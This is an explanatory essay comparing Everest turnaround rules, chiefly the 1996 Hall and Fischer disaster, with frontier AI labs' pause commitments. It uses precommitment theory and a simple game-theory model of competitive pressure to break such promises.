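# Turnaround rules on Everest and pause commitments at AI labs: advance promises to stop under commercial competition

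## What a turnaround rule is and why people commit to one in advance

A turnaround time is the hour, set before a summit attempt, when climbers must start down wherever they are. On Mount Everest it is usually about two in the afternoon. It is an example of a stop rule, which sets in advance the condition under which an activity must halt. Some of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have also adopted stop rules, promising to stop training or releasing a model if its dangers exceed what their safeguards can handle. In both settings, the people who make the promise can expect pressure to break it when they are supposed to stop, much of it from rivals and from the people paying them. They have kept some of these promises and broken others.

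### A summit day on Everest

Most climbers on the Nepal side start at around midnight from the South Col, a saddle just under 8,000 metres. The climber and chronicler Alan Arnette, in *Mt. Everest Southeast Ridge*, allows three to six hours to a ledge called the Balcony, another three to five to the South Summit, and up to about two along a narrow ridge to the top. The descent to the South Col takes three to seven hours, and the round trip nine to eighteen. Arnette's own round trip in 2011 took eleven hours. He left at 9.20 in the evening and reached the summit at five in the morning, far ahead of any afternoon limit. Queues and slow climbers can use up all of that margin. Charlotte Fox (1997), in *A Time To Live, A Time To Die*, describes taking nearly fourteen hours to climb the 2,800 feet to the summit in May 1996, on the day a storm caught two guided expeditions high on the mountain.

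Bottled oxygen sets a second limit. Of the 851 people who reached the top in spring 2025, all but four used it. A climber has three cylinders for the summit push and hopes each will last about six hours at 3 litres a minute, according to mounteverest.info's *Climbing Everest Without Oxygen*, which puts the whole supply at 12 to 18 hours. A Russian-made Poisk cylinder lasts six hours at 2 litres a minute, according to Arnette's *Oxygen on Everest*, so it holds about 720 litres. At 3 litres a minute it would last four hours, and three would last twelve, which matches the lower figure. Fox's party changed bottles at the Balcony and again at the South Summit, and the last bottle had to cover the summit and the descent to the South Col. The other guided team's bottles that day would run out by four or five in the afternoon, according to LitCharts' *Into Thin Air*, a study guide to Jon Krakauer's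 book about the disaster.

Delays also cause further delays. In *Fastest known times on Everest*, Mark Horrell recalls that on his summit day, on the Tibetan side, the Sherpa climbing with him worried about the oxygen supply and cut Horrell's flow from 2 litres a minute to 1 at about 8,700 metres. Horrell slowed drastically, was the last person on that side to reach the summit, and had a very hard descent. He now thinks the cut was a mistake.

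The third limit is daylight. Fox looked at her watch at the Balcony at six in the evening and counted one hour until dark.

The two o'clock limit can be derived from these figures. The *Timeline of the 1996 Mount Everest disaster* gives the plan for 10 May 1996 as leaving at midnight, reaching the summit at noon and getting back to camp at six in the evening. If a party turned round at two instead and came down in the planned six hours, it would reach the tents at eight, an hour after dark and two hours after even a generous oxygen supply had run out. To stay inside both limits it would have to get down in four hours, which is near the fast end of Arnette's range. A party that turned at four would have almost no chance of that. Two o'clock is therefore a late limit with little slack. The danger it guards against is mostly on the way down. By December 2025, 98 of the 339 people known to have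 died on Everest had died while descending from a summit bid.

The exact hour is partly convention. The American climber Ed Viesturs writes in National Geographic that two o'clock is the standard turnaround time, while Nepal Trekking Routes' *What Is the 2 PM Rule on Everest?* notes that teams set their own cutoff according to weather, route and pace. But the hour applies strictly, wherever the climbers are. *The Single Deadliest Day for Climbers on Mount Everest* (Roos, 2026) reports that one leader in 1996 told his clients they would have to turn round at two even if they were only a few hundred feet from the top.

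### Why climbers choose the hour beforehand

A fixed turnaround time makes sense only if climbers would make a worse decision on the ridge than in camp, despite having better information. By two in the afternoon they know far more about the weather, their own strength and the oxygen left, and following the rule means ignoring what they have learned.

Thin air is one reason to think so. *Breaking limits* (Zelenkova, 2026) followed a recreational climber who reached the summit in May 2025 on 3 litres of bottled oxygen a minute. His blood oxygen saturation there was 70 per cent, compared with 95 or more for a healthy person at sea level. He had skipped the usual weeks of acclimatisation on the mountain, so others may do somewhat better. The evidence that altitude impairs thinking is mixed. Trekkers in the *Caudwell Xtreme Everest* study did worse on every test at Base Camp, at 5,300 metres,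 and had not fully recovered after returning to Kathmandu. But *Cognition and Neuropsychological Changes at Altitude* (Bliemsrieder, Weiss and colleagues, 2022), a review of 52 studies, found impairment in 64.7 per cent of laboratory results and only 33.6 per cent of field results, a difference the reviewers attribute to acclimatisation. Apart from one study whose highest point was the summit, the field sites were no higher than 7,200 metres, and the review excluded studies designed to test altitude together with sleep loss or exercise. The evidence therefore largely doesn't cover a climber deciding whether to turn back at 8,700 metres after a night without sleep. Judgement very probably suffers there, but these studies don't show by how much.

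Even a clear-headed climber would still feel the pull. An expedition on the Nepal side now costs close to $60,000 with a Sherpa-led company and $100,000 or more with a Western one, by Arnette's figures, and in 2025 climbers took 28 days on average to reach the summit. That money and time are sunk costs. Neither going on nor turning back recovers them, so they shouldn't affect the choice, but people let them. Part of the pull is reasonable, though. A hundred metres below the top, the summit may be only an hour away, whereas a second attempt would take another year and another fee. As the climber gets closer, the time and effort needed to reach the summit shrink, while the consequences of being late don't appear until the descent. Krakauer, who climbed as a client in 1996, told *Outside* magazine that the psychology of most Everest climbers makes it "hard as hell for us to quit", a remark that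 Roos quotes.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1982) precisely described this kind of reversal in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*. A person acts on preferences that differ from the ones they held earlier, and they would have chosen differently if they could have made a binding decision at that earlier time. Schelling's example is a hotel guest who asks for a room without a television because they know they will want to watch a film that night. Ordinary planning would serve that later preference, but in this case, as he put it, "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences." He listed absorption in a task and the exhilaration that comes with success among the states that cause such reversals, and a climber within sight of the summit may well be in both.

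Precommitment means binding oneself now to a later action that one expects to be tempted to avoid. It is hard to say whether the earlier self should prevail, and Schelling did not think he had settled the question. His opening example is Captain Ahab in a film of *Moby Dick*, pleading not to be burnt while his crew hold him down so that the blacksmith can cauterise the stump of his leg. Schelling first thought this an easy case, since Ahab would surely be grateful afterwards. He then noticed that he was not the one in pain, which made him distrust his own boldness. A climber who agrees at Base Camp to turn around at two o'clock is in a similar position, because agreeing is easy there. A fixed hour will also sometimes turn back a strong party in settled weather that would have got down safely. Anyone who adopts a stop rule is betting that these losses are smaller than the losses from leaving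 the choice to whoever is on the ridge.

### Private resolutions and enforceable promises

The standard example of precommitment is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without being drawn to his death by their song. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story as the starting point for a general account of why and how people bind themselves. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), he writes that they do it to guard against passion, changes in their preferences, and time-inconsistency, where a plan that looked best in advance stops looking best merely because time has passed. They bind themselves by removing options, attaching penalties to them, making them available only after a delay, or keeping themselves ignorant that the options exist.

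Elster also gave a formal definition of commitment, which the philosopher Bruno Verbeek restates. Let A be the set of options a person will have later if she does nothing now, and B the set she will have if she takes some step now. The step commits her when B is a proper subset of A, meaning that the step removes at least one option and adds none. The rope around Ulysses meets this definition, but a turnaround time alone does not, because a climber who has only resolved to turn back at two o'clock can still change her mind and keep climbing. Announcing the time can at most add a penalty for continuing, and only if someone else is willing to impose it.

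The law makes much the same distinction. Schelling observed that a promise needs an addressee and that "One may not contract with himself." He called a promise without an addressee a vow, a term he took from the legal scholar Charles Fried, and noted that it has no standing in court. The person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it, so someone who makes a promise to themselves can cancel it at any time. Someone who checks into a weight-loss clinic cannot legally oblige the staff to keep them there once they ask to leave. They can, however, agree to pay the clinic only if it succeeds in keeping them, which gives the staff a reason to resist the request.

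A mountaineer who privately decides to turn around at two o'clock has made a vow, while a client who agrees on that time with a guide has made a promise that the guide can enforce, at least by refusing to lead any further. But the guide can also waive the promise, and has a motive to do so when next year's bookings depend on how many clients reach the top. In Schelling's clinic, by contrast, the fee is a reason to enforce the promise.

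It is also unclear whom such a rule is meant to bind. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip's objection to his earlier work that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view of constitutions, and pointed out that Ulysses had put wax in the rowers' ears. An expedition leader who announces a turnaround time is likewise mainly restricting the clients, and may have nobody above him who will hold him to it. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew should know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the order or the one who later countermands it. The rowers do not face this question because the wax keeps them from hearing the song or the counter-order, whereas a guide near the summit hears every plea to continue and usually wants to reach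 the top too.

Some arrangements are harder to break. Elster's chapter on constitutions, *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes Spinoza on the kings of Persia, who had no power to repeal a law once it was established. Schelling found a milder device most often in actual law. This is compulsory delay, such as a second reading of a bill, which defeats any impulse that passes before the wait is over. Delay is no use on a summit ridge, where climbers use up oxygen as they wait, but a company deciding whether to release a product can wait more easily.

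### The same form of promise at AI companies

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time. Several of these labs publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out how the lab will test for and limit severe risks from its models, such as a model helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. The policy typically defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards, including security against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous requests. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, testers give it tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity and try to draw out its best performance, so they can learn what a determined user could get from it.

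A pause commitment is a lab's promise to halt training or release if it reaches a threshold without the required safeguards. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made one in 2023 and removed it in 2026. A pause commitment works like a turnaround time, except that the trigger is a measured level of danger instead of an hour. Climbers can check the hour on a watch, but a lab learns that it has crossed a threshold from tests that it often designs and interprets itself. A lab can also usually amend the policy it wrote, so it is less bound than Spinoza's kings. Both kinds of promise face client pressure, which is pressure to continue from the people who pay. On Everest these are the climbing clients, and at a lab they are customers and investors.

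### An invented example: two rival operators

Suppose two companies guide clients up the same mountain, and each must decide whether to keep or break its turnaround rule. The numbers are invented and represent a season's earnings after accident costs.

| | Operator B keeps the rule | Operator B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator A keeps the rule** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
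| **Operator A breaks the rule** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

An operator that breaks the rule alone puts more clients on the summit and wins bookings from its rival. If both break it, neither gains an edge and both carry the extra risk. If operator B keeps the rule, operator A earns 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the rule, A earns 2 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it. A therefore gains 1 by breaking the rule whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both break it and earn 2 each, even though each would earn 3 if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and operators can end up in one without being reckless or confused.

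Now add a penalty F, perhaps a fine or a lost permit, which falls on a breaker with probability q. Breaking then costs qF on average. Against a rival who keeps the rule, A compares 3 with 4 − qF; against one who breaks it, 1 with 2 − qF. In both comparisons keeping pays when qF is greater than 1. Writing g for the gain from breaking, the general condition is

qF > g.

Enforcement sets the penalty F, monitoring sets the chance q that a breaker is punished, and client pressure raises the gain g from breaking the promise. Because F and q multiply, neither penalties nor monitoring can deter a breach without the other. With F at 4 and g at 1, the chance of punishment must exceed one in four to deter a breach. If clients offer bonuses that raise g to 3, the chance must exceed three in four. Once g exceeds 4, only a larger penalty will work, because q cannot rise above 1.

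The example makes the gain from breaking the rule the same whatever the rival does, and this simplification matters. If the lone keeper earned 0 instead of 1, breaking would still gain 1 against a rival who keeps the rule, but it would gain 2 against a rival who breaks it. If qF is 1.5, each operator then does best to keep the rule if the other keeps it and to break it if the other breaks it. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each operator expects the other to do.

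The model omits reputation. Clients may avoid a company known for taking risks, which lowers g, or choose the one with the most summits, which raises it. The model also assumes a single season. If the two operators compete every year, and each would respond to a breach by breaking the rule in every later season, an operator that breaks it gains 1 now and loses 1 every season after. Neither then gains by breaking the rule, even without an outside penalty, provided that each operator values next season at least half as much as this one and can see what the other did.

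The operator's own risk of death is also missing. A guide who leads clients up after the deadline shares their danger, which acts as an extra penalty that no authority has to impose. That penalty is not always enough, since the leaders of both guided expeditions caught in the storm of May 1996 were among the dead.

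## Everest, 10 May 1996: two rival guided expeditions pass their turnaround time

Rob Hall, a New Zealander, ran Adventure Consultants, and Scott Fischer, an American, ran Mountain Madness. They were friends who competed for the same customers, and they had agreed to take their clients to the summit on the same day, 10 May 1996. Both had talked beforehand about turning round by early afternoon. Fifteen of their guides and clients reached the top, nine of them after two o'clock and the last after four. Hall, Fischer, Andy Harris (a guide on Hall's team) and two of Hall's clients, Yasuko Namba and Doug Hansen, died in the storm before they could get back to camp.

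### Two companies and the American market

Hall charged $65,000 per client in 1996, and no other guiding company charged more. He had put 39 climbers on the summit between 1990 and 1995, and Roos notes that Hall advertised a 100 per cent success rate. But in 1995 none of his clients reached the top. Jon Krakauer, writing for *Outside* within two months of the 1996 climb, judged that another such year would have been very bad for business.

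Fischer had climbed Everest once, in 1994, and had never guided it. In *Into Thin Air* (1997), the book that grew out of the article, Krakauer reports that Fischer took home only about $12,000 in 1995 and hoped that fees like Hall's would make his company profitable.

Hall in turn worried about Fischer. He told Krakauer at Base Camp that 80 or 90 per cent of the potential market for guided climbs of Everest and the other continents' highest peaks was in the United States, and that Fischer, who was based there, would have a great advantage once he had established himself on Everest. Hall therefore wanted Krakauer on his team. *Outside* had expected to send its reporter with Fischer, but Hall made a better offer. He would accept $10,000 in cash and take the rest of his full price, $55,000, as advertising in the magazine. Fischer was furious but would not match the offer.

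Fischer also had a well-known client, Sandy Hill Pittman, a New Yorker on her third Everest expedition who was filing daily reports for an NBC website. Fischer told his publicist that Pittman would probably appear on television talk shows if he got her to the summit, and wondered whether she would share the credit with him. The American Alpine Club's *After Thin Air* reports that three people were broadcasting the ascent on the internet and that Fischer was making videos. This coverage meant that American customers would quickly learn whether the expedition had succeeded.

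Hansen, a postal worker from near Seattle, had paid for the trip by working night shifts and doing construction jobs by day. In 1995 Hall had turned him and three other clients back 330 feet below the summit because it was late and deep, unstable snow covered the ridge. Hansen told Krakauer that he had thought about the summit every day since. Hall felt sorry for him, cut his fee substantially and talked him into returning. Hall stood to earn less from Hansen than from most of the other clients, but Krakauer suspects that having persuaded him to come back made it especially hard for Hall to refuse him a second time.

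### One o'clock, two o'clock or no fixed hour

Sources disagree about the turnaround time Hall gave his clients. ExplorersWeb's *The 1996 Everest Tragedy, 30 Years Later* (2026) gives two o'clock for everyone, and Roos also writes that Hall named two. Krakauer recalls in his article that Hall said it would probably be one. Mission-Centered Solutions' *Case Study* (2010), a training document based on Krakauer's book, also gives one o'clock as the time the clients understood.

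Krakauer's book is less definite. After interviewing most of the people involved, several of them more than once, he reported that Hall had considered both hours at Base Camp and never said which would apply. The clients understood only vaguely that Hall would decide on the day, after looking at the weather, and would then turn everyone round himself. This version is probably the most accurate. Krakauer was there, he corrected his own earlier statement, and his account explains why people remembered different hours. It also means that Hall left until summit day a decision that a turnaround time is supposed to settle in advance, although he had repeatedly lectured his clients about setting a deadline and keeping to it.

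Neal Beidleman, a guide on Fischer's team, told Krakauer that the team had adopted a definite turnaround time of two o'clock at Hall's suggestion, and that anybody not "within spitting distance" of the summit by then had to go down. That phrase left room for argument, because a climber ten minutes below the top at two could reasonably claim to be close enough, though one an hour below could not.

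At 1 p.m. that day, the leading climbers were still at the Hillary Step, a 40-foot wall of rock and ice below the summit. A strict 1 p.m. turnaround rule would have sent back every client on both teams, while a strict 2 p.m. rule would have let six guides and clients reach the top.

### How the teams lost the morning

A gale blew across the South Col until 7.30 pm on 9 May. After it dropped, Hall's party left at about 11.30 pm and Fischer's half an hour later. A Taiwanese team followed, although its leader had promised to stay off the summit on 10 May. In all, 33 climbers set out.

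Nobody had reached the top yet that spring, so the steep ground on the upper ridge had no ropes except a few old remnants. Hall and Fischer had agreed that each would send two Sherpas 90 minutes ahead of the clients to fix new ones, but none went. Lopsang Jangbu, Fischer's head Sherpa, later said the leaders had dropped the plan because they had heard, wrongly, that a Montenegrin team had already roped the route as far as the South Summit. If so, they told none of the three guides who survived, and Krakauer points out that both head Sherpas still set out carrying 300 feet of rope.

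Krakauer spent more than three hours that morning waiting. He reached the Balcony at 5.30 with Ang Dorje, Hall's head Sherpa, and the two could have gone ahead to fix ropes. But Hall wanted his clients to stay close together as far as the Balcony and had forbidden Krakauer to go ahead, so Krakauer waited until 7.10. At 28,000 feet, he and other clients stood at a series of rock steps for nearly an hour while Beidleman ran out a rope. He reached the South Summit at eleven and waited another hour. Ang Dorje declined to rope the final ridge, perhaps because none of Fischer's Sherpas was there to share the work. At noon Beidleman, Harris, Krakauer and Anatoli Boukreev, Fischer's senior guide, began roping it themselves.

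These three waits add up to more than three and a half hours, which is longer than anyone overran the two o'clock deadline. Climbers further back waited in different places and for different lengths of time, so the total doesn't apply to everyone. But if the ropes had been in place, most of the party would probably have reached the summit before the deadline.

Lopsang was not at the front because he was far down the slope, towing Pittman on a short rope. Several climbers saw him towing her for five or six hours. Pittman remembers an hour or an hour and a half, and says he did it against her wishes. Lopsang told one of Fischer's friends that he had mistaken her for another client in the dark. But in a recorded interview he told Krakauer that Fischer wanted every client to reach the summit, and that he took Pittman first because he expected her to be the slowest. The day before, he had also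 carried her satellite phone to the South Col as part of an 80-pound load. Schaffer (2026) interviewed Krakauer thirty years later for *I wish I'd never gone*. By then Krakauer was clear that Pittman had not caused the disaster and that Fischer should have refused to let Lopsang carry the equipment.

If Lopsang's recorded explanation is right, client pressure had already used up some of the day's spare time before the turnaround deadline. He was helping one slow client get to the top when he should have been fixing ropes for all of them.

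### Summit times and deaths

The times below come from *Into Thin Air* and a timeline that Mission-Centered Solutions drew from it. They cover guides and clients but not Sherpas.

| Reached the summit | Hall's team | Fischer's team |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly after 1.00 | | Boukreev |
| 1.12 | Krakauer | |
| A few minutes later | Harris (died) | |
| 1.25 | | Beidleman, Martin Adams |
| 1.45 | | Klev Schoening |
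| About 2.10 to 2.15 | Hall (died), Mike Groom, Namba (died) | Pittman, Charlotte Fox, Tim Madsen, Lene Gammelgaard |
| 3.40 | | Fischer (died) |
| After 4.00 | Hansen (died) | |

Four of the nine climbers who reached the summit after 2 p.m. died, compared with one of the six who arrived earlier. That climber, Harris, died after going back up to help Hall and Hansen.

Most of the late arrivals reached the summit only ten or fifteen minutes after the two o'clock turnaround time. The long delays came from waiting there past two, which broke the rule just as climbing past two did. Beidleman arrived at 1.25 and did not start down until 3.10. A bump in the ridge hides the route from anyone standing on top, so at two o'clock he could not see how far away his remaining clients were. He told Krakauer that whenever he stood up to leave, another of them appeared. Hall arrived at about 2.10 and stayed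 for Hansen, whom he believed to be just below the top. Hansen came into view at about four, and Hall went down to help him up the last stretch.

At half past four Hall radioed from above the Hillary Step that he and Hansen urgently needed oxygen. Hansen had run out and could barely move. Harris, who was at or near the South Summit and no longer thinking clearly, broke in to say that the bottles stored there were empty, though at least two were full. An hour later Harris started back up with oxygen. Guy Cotter, a friend of Hall's who was guiding on a nearby peak, urged Hall over the radio to leave Hansen and save himself. Hall refused. By a quarter to five the next morning he had reached the South Summit, without Hansen or Harris, and could go no further. He last spoke on the radio at 6.20 that evening, to his wife in New Zealand.

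Light snow had begun on the upper ridge after three. ExplorersWeb says the real storm started at five, and Boukreev said the blizzard began at six. Krakauer reached his tent at about 6.45. Beidleman, Groom and the clients with them reached the South Col at around eight but could not find the tents, about 350 yards away, in the dark. Some of the group walked in after midnight, when the sky cleared for a while. Boukreev then went out alone and brought back Fox, Pittman and Madsen. Namba died on the Col. Fischer had collapsed 1,200 feet above it and was dead when Boukreev reached him the following evening. Three Indian climbers died in the same storm on the Tibetan side.

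### Who could enforce the hour

The day before the team left Base Camp, Hall told his clients that he would tolerate no dissent high on the mountain. "My word will be absolute law, beyond appeal," he said. Roberto (2005), in *Teaching Business Leadership Using Non-Business Case Studies*, explains that Hall wanted to prevent arguments from clients he might have to send down. This was sensible, because the year before, Lopsang, then working for Hall, had ignored his order to turn round, untied from the guide he was with and gone on to the summit alone. But forbidding clients to question the leader helps enforce a deadline only as long as the leader keeps to it. When Hall fell behind, none of his clients felt entitled to say so.

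Beck Weathers, a pathologist from Dallas and one of the clients, nearly died because he kept a promise to wait. At the Balcony he could hardly see, because the altitude had impaired his vision after earlier eye surgery. Hall made him promise to stay there until Hall returned from the summit, so that Hall would know where to find him. Shortly after noon three teammates passed on their way down, and Weathers let them go without him because of his promise. He was still there, shivering violently, when Krakauer arrived at 4.45. He spent that night in the open, walked into camp the next afternoon after everyone had assumed he was dead, and lost his right hand. Waiting would have been safe enough if Hall had returned by mid-afternoon.

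On Fischer's team, Fischer was responsible for turning clients round. Beidleman had told him that, as the third guide, he did not feel comfortable ordering down people who had paid $65,000. Fischer was paying Beidleman $10,000 and Boukreev $25,000, and Beidleman was well aware that this ranked him below Boukreev. He later said that he had tried not to be pushy and regretted not speaking up. Roberto quotes a similar passage from *The Climb*, Boukreev's account with G. Weston DeWalt. Boukreev wrote that his English was limited and that he had played down his intuitions so as not to seem argumentative.

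The arrangement also left Fischer, who had to enforce the turnaround time, in the wrong place to do it. He planned to climb last and pick up stragglers, which works if the person at the back is strong enough to catch the others. But he was exhausted, possibly ill with a recurring fever, and behind all his clients for most of the day, and he could not turn round people who were an hour ahead of him. He and Lopsang carried the team's only radios, so Beidleman, who sat on the summit looking at his watch, could not ask Fischer what to do.

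Sherpas were on the summit too, but Krakauer told Schaffer that in 1996 they were too deferential to turn clients around. Hall radioed Base Camp with the good news soon after reaching the top. His camp manager passed it to the company's office in New Zealand, which faxed friends and families. Hall's own employees were the people off the mountain best placed to notice the time, but they treated the call as a success.

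Of Fischer's guides, Boukreev came closest to keeping the two o'clock turnaround time. He started down at about half past two and was in camp by five. Krakauer criticised him sharply for leaving clients behind and for guiding without bottled oxygen, which made it hard for him to stand and wait in the cold. Boukreev's reply in *The Climb*, as ExplorersWeb summarises it, was that Fischer had approved the early descent so that he would have the strength for a rescue. He did then carry out a rescue, but the group might not have got lost if he had stayed with it. Neither company seems to have settled what a guide should do if his clients were still climbing at two o'clock. Beidleman stayed with his clients and descended very late as a result.

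### The clients who went down at half past eleven

Three of Hall's clients did what the rule required. Stuart Hutchison, a Canadian cardiologist, John Taske, an Australian anaesthetist, and Lou Kasischke, a lawyer from Michigan, were near the back of the line at the rock steps, stuck behind the Taiwanese. At about eleven Hall told Hutchison and Taske that the summit was still three hours away, then hurried on to try to pass the Taiwanese. Kasischke was reluctant to turn back, but the other two persuaded him, and at 11.30 they turned round. Hall sent two Sherpas down with them. They were back at the South Col by about two, roughly when most of their teammates were nearing the top.

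Hutchison assumed the deadline was one o'clock. At eleven the summit was forecast to be three hours away, so he could not reach it in time. If he had believed the deadline was two, the same forecast would have put him at the top exactly on time, and he might well have kept going. The three men had a definite hour to check their progress against, even though Hall had apparently never confirmed it.

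They also decided early, at 11.30, based on a forecast, when the summit was still hours away. Nobody on either team who reached the South Summit turned back before the top. This suggests that the practical moment for keeping a turnaround time comes well before the time itself, while the summit is still too far away to tempt climbers much.

Better judgement explains only part of the difference. These clients were behind the queue, so they could see more clearly than the people in front that they would run out of time. Kasischke had staggered into Camp Three two days earlier saying he was finished. Frank Fischbeck, a publisher from Hong Kong on his fourth attempt, had turned back during the night simply because the day didn't feel right. Still, each of the four had spent as much as $70,000 and weeks of effort, and all four survived. Hutchison was fit enough that night to go out into the storm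 six times to look for the missing, though he never dared go more than a few yards from the tents.

### Sunk costs, silence and overconfidence

*Lessons from Everest* (Roberto, 2002), the best-known academic account, explains the disaster at the level of the individual, the group and the whole system, and treats the three as complementary.

Roberto points to sunk costs to explain individual climbers' decisions. These surely mattered, but they can't explain who turned round. Fischbeck, Hutchison, Taske and Kasischke turned round even though they had paid as much as anyone. Hansen, the most determined to go on, had paid a reduced fee, though he had also paid for an expedition the year before. How close climbers were to the summit fits their decisions better than how much they had spent.

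The group-level explanation, that people with doubts kept quiet, rests on firmer evidence because Beidleman and Boukreev both described their own silence. The members of each team also barely knew one another, and Krakauer called his own "a team in name only". Roberto (2016) contrasted them with the film crew on Everest that May, who shared the goal of getting a fifty-pound camera to the top, while Hall's and Fischer's clients each wanted a personal summit. The three men who turned back also support the explanation, since they decided by talking to one another. But they left without challenging Hall's decision to continue, and nothing they did affected the climbers ahead.

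Giving Hall's clients more freedom to argue would not have been enough, because a client who can dispute every order can also dispute the order to go down, which is what Hall feared. He could have addressed that fear with a narrower rule under which any guide could call the turnaround and nobody, including the leader, could cancel it.

Roberto's third level is the system, in which small failures combine. The unfixed ropes, the satellite phone, the missing radios and Harris's mistake about the oxygen all fit this pattern. This explains how the teams came to be late, but it explains less about why the leaders then carried on.

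Another academic paper, *Deliverance, Denial, and the Death Zone*, attributes the disaster to narcissism and regression, the psychoanalytic term for adults falling back on childlike behaviour. Krakauer describes something like regression when he writes that he failed to see how ill Harris was at the South Summit because he thought of Harris as an invincible guide who was there to look after him. Narcissism is much harder to test in men who died on the mountain, and it doesn't obviously predict which of several driven and wealthy clients would turn back.

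Hall's words and record help test whether he was simply overconfident. When Krakauer doubted that he could acclimatise in time, Hall answered that his method had worked 39 times. In 1995 Hall and his guides had brought down a climber who passed out at 28,700 feet, and everyone survived. The film-maker David Breashears told Krakauer that Hall had enjoyed brilliant weather season after season and had never met a storm high on the mountain. On the walk in to Base Camp, Hall agreed with a doctor at a local clinic that a major disaster involving clients was bound to happen, but he thought it would happen to another team and that his own would have to carry out the rescue. Someone who believes this may sincerely support a deadline for guides in general and still think he can safely stretch it himself.

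### Whether the storm mattered more than the hour

Krakauer's article contains a strong argument for blaming the weather. He called the storm a fairly typical Everest squall, and judged that probably nobody would have died if it had come two hours later, but that it could have killed 18 or 20 people if it had come an hour earlier. On this view the climbers were unlucky, and nobody would have remarked on the same lateness in another year.

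But climbers who had started down earlier would also have gained time before the storm. Beidleman's group left the summit at 3.10 and reached the South Col at about eight. If they had turned at two and kept the same pace, they would have arrived shortly before seven, at about the time Krakauer did. He was exhausted and kept losing sight of the tents in the snow, but he found them. The group would probably have found them too, and might have moved faster with more daylight. Namba was with the group by the end, so an earlier turnaround might well have saved her.

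Hall and Hansen were in trouble before the storm broke. They called for oxygen at half past four, when only cloud and light snow had reached the ridge. At two o'clock Hansen had not yet climbed the Hillary Step. If anyone had turned him around then, he would have been descending under his own power, with full bottles close by at the South Summit. Hall would have had no reason to stay on the ridge, and Harris no reason to climb back up it. It is less clear whether an earlier descent would have saved Fischer, who was already very weak by early afternoon. The storm made everyone's position much worse and ended most hope of rescue, but keeping to the two o'clock turnaround time would probably have prevented most of the deaths on the two teams.

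### How much the accounts can support

This account depends on the memories of people short of oxygen and sleep. Krakauer once asked three others about an incident that all four had witnessed, and they could not agree on when it happened, what anyone had said or even who was there. His worst mistake was reporting in *Outside* that Harris had reached the edge of camp and then probably walked off a cliff. The man he had seen was Martin Adams, one of Fischer's clients, and Harris had never come down. Roos was still repeating the mistaken version in 2026. Krakauer also changed the time Hansen reached the summit, from some time after three in the article to after four in the book.

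Later retellings don't provide much independent confirmation. Mission-Centered Solutions took its timeline from Krakauer's book, and Roberto quotes the book throughout. The order of events is still fairly certain, because Krakauer checked times where he could against radio logs from Base Camp, where people were thinking more clearly. Private conversations and motives are much less certain.

Krakauer has become firmer in claiming that competition drove the leaders on. In 1996 he suggested only that Hall and Fischer "may have been playing chicken", each waiting for the other to turn round first. By 2026 he was telling Schaffer that his own presence had distorted Hall's judgement, and that Hall had felt pressure to get as many clients up as possible because Fischer's were all succeeding. He had some new evidence from Fischbeck, who turned back during the night and had recently told him that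 Hall tried to talk him into going on. Hansen also stepped out of the line that night, feeling cold and ill, and rejoined it after speaking to Hall. Krakauer now says that Hall persuaded Hansen to continue, but in his book he wrote that nobody overheard the conversation.

When Krakauer met Hall above the Hillary Step and thanked him, Hall replied that he wished he could have got more clients to the top. Five of his eight had given up, while all six who had set out with Fischer were at the summit or still on their way. Hall's reply is evidence that he was disappointed, but it doesn't show that he waited for Hansen in order to keep up with Fischer, since he also had a personal obligation to Hansen. Rivalry explains Fischer's lateness even less well. By the time he reached the summit at 3.40, all his clients had been there and left, so he had none left to get up ahead of Hall's.

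The evidence for client pressure in a broader sense is better, because it comes from people describing their own behaviour. Beidleman said he was uncomfortable turning round clients who had paid so much, and Lopsang said he towed Pittman because his employer wanted everyone to reach the summit, but neither mentioned beating Hall.

In 1995 Hall reached the South Summit with Hansen at about half past one and ended the attempt. Fischer was not yet guiding on Everest, and Hall did not have a failed season behind him. Both differences fit the idea that competition changed his behaviour in 1996. The comparison is only a partial test, because in 1995 he could also see deep, unstable snow on the ridge ahead, while on 10 May 1996 the summit was still in bright sunshine at three o'clock.

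## Guides and climbers who did turn back, and what it cost them

Shortly before his own summit attempt in May 1996, Rob Hall praised Göran Kropp, a Swede climbing alone, for turning round about a hundred metres below the top. "With enough determination, any bloody idiot can get up this hill," Hall said, adding that the trick was to get back down alive. IndustryWeek quotes the remark from Krakauer's book.

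Kropp's retreat is one of four well-documented stops on Everest. Writers remember them largely because a storm, an avalanche or a lawsuit followed. These cases show who had the power to stop and who bore the losses, but not how often climbers keep their turnaround rules, because few people write about a party that turns back on an ordinary day.

### Göran Kropp, 3 May 1996

Kropp wanted to travel from his home to the summit and back by his own strength. He left Stockholm by bicycle in October 1995, pulling a trailer, and carried 65 kilograms of gear on foot from the end of the road in Nepal. He used no bottled oxygen and found his own way through the lower part of the mountain to avoid using other teams' ropes and ladders. He wrote in *The American Alpine Journal* (1997) that he failed on his first attempt, just below the South Summit, because he was too tired and two in the afternoon was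 too late.

Other sources differ on where Kropp turned back. The Seattle Times obituary, *Adventurer is killed in fall* (2002), puts him a few dozen metres from the summit. The notes on his climb in the Himalayan Database's *Everest* record say 8,000 metres, which must be a mistake, because they also say that his companion turned back at 8,300 metres while Kropp went on. Kropp's own account fits the figure in IndustryWeek, 28,700 feet, which is roughly the height of the South Summit.

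IndustryWeek puts Kropp less than an hour from the top, which is probably optimistic. Arnette allows up to two hours for that stretch, and Kropp was breaking trail through deep snow without oxygen. He could easily have reached the summit at four o'clock or later, as Doug Hansen did a week later.

Kropp may have been following a rule when he turned back, or he may have made a good decision on the spot. IndustryWeek describes a turnaround time planned beforehand, but Kropp's own report and the Himalayan Database notes mention only that he judged it too late to go on.

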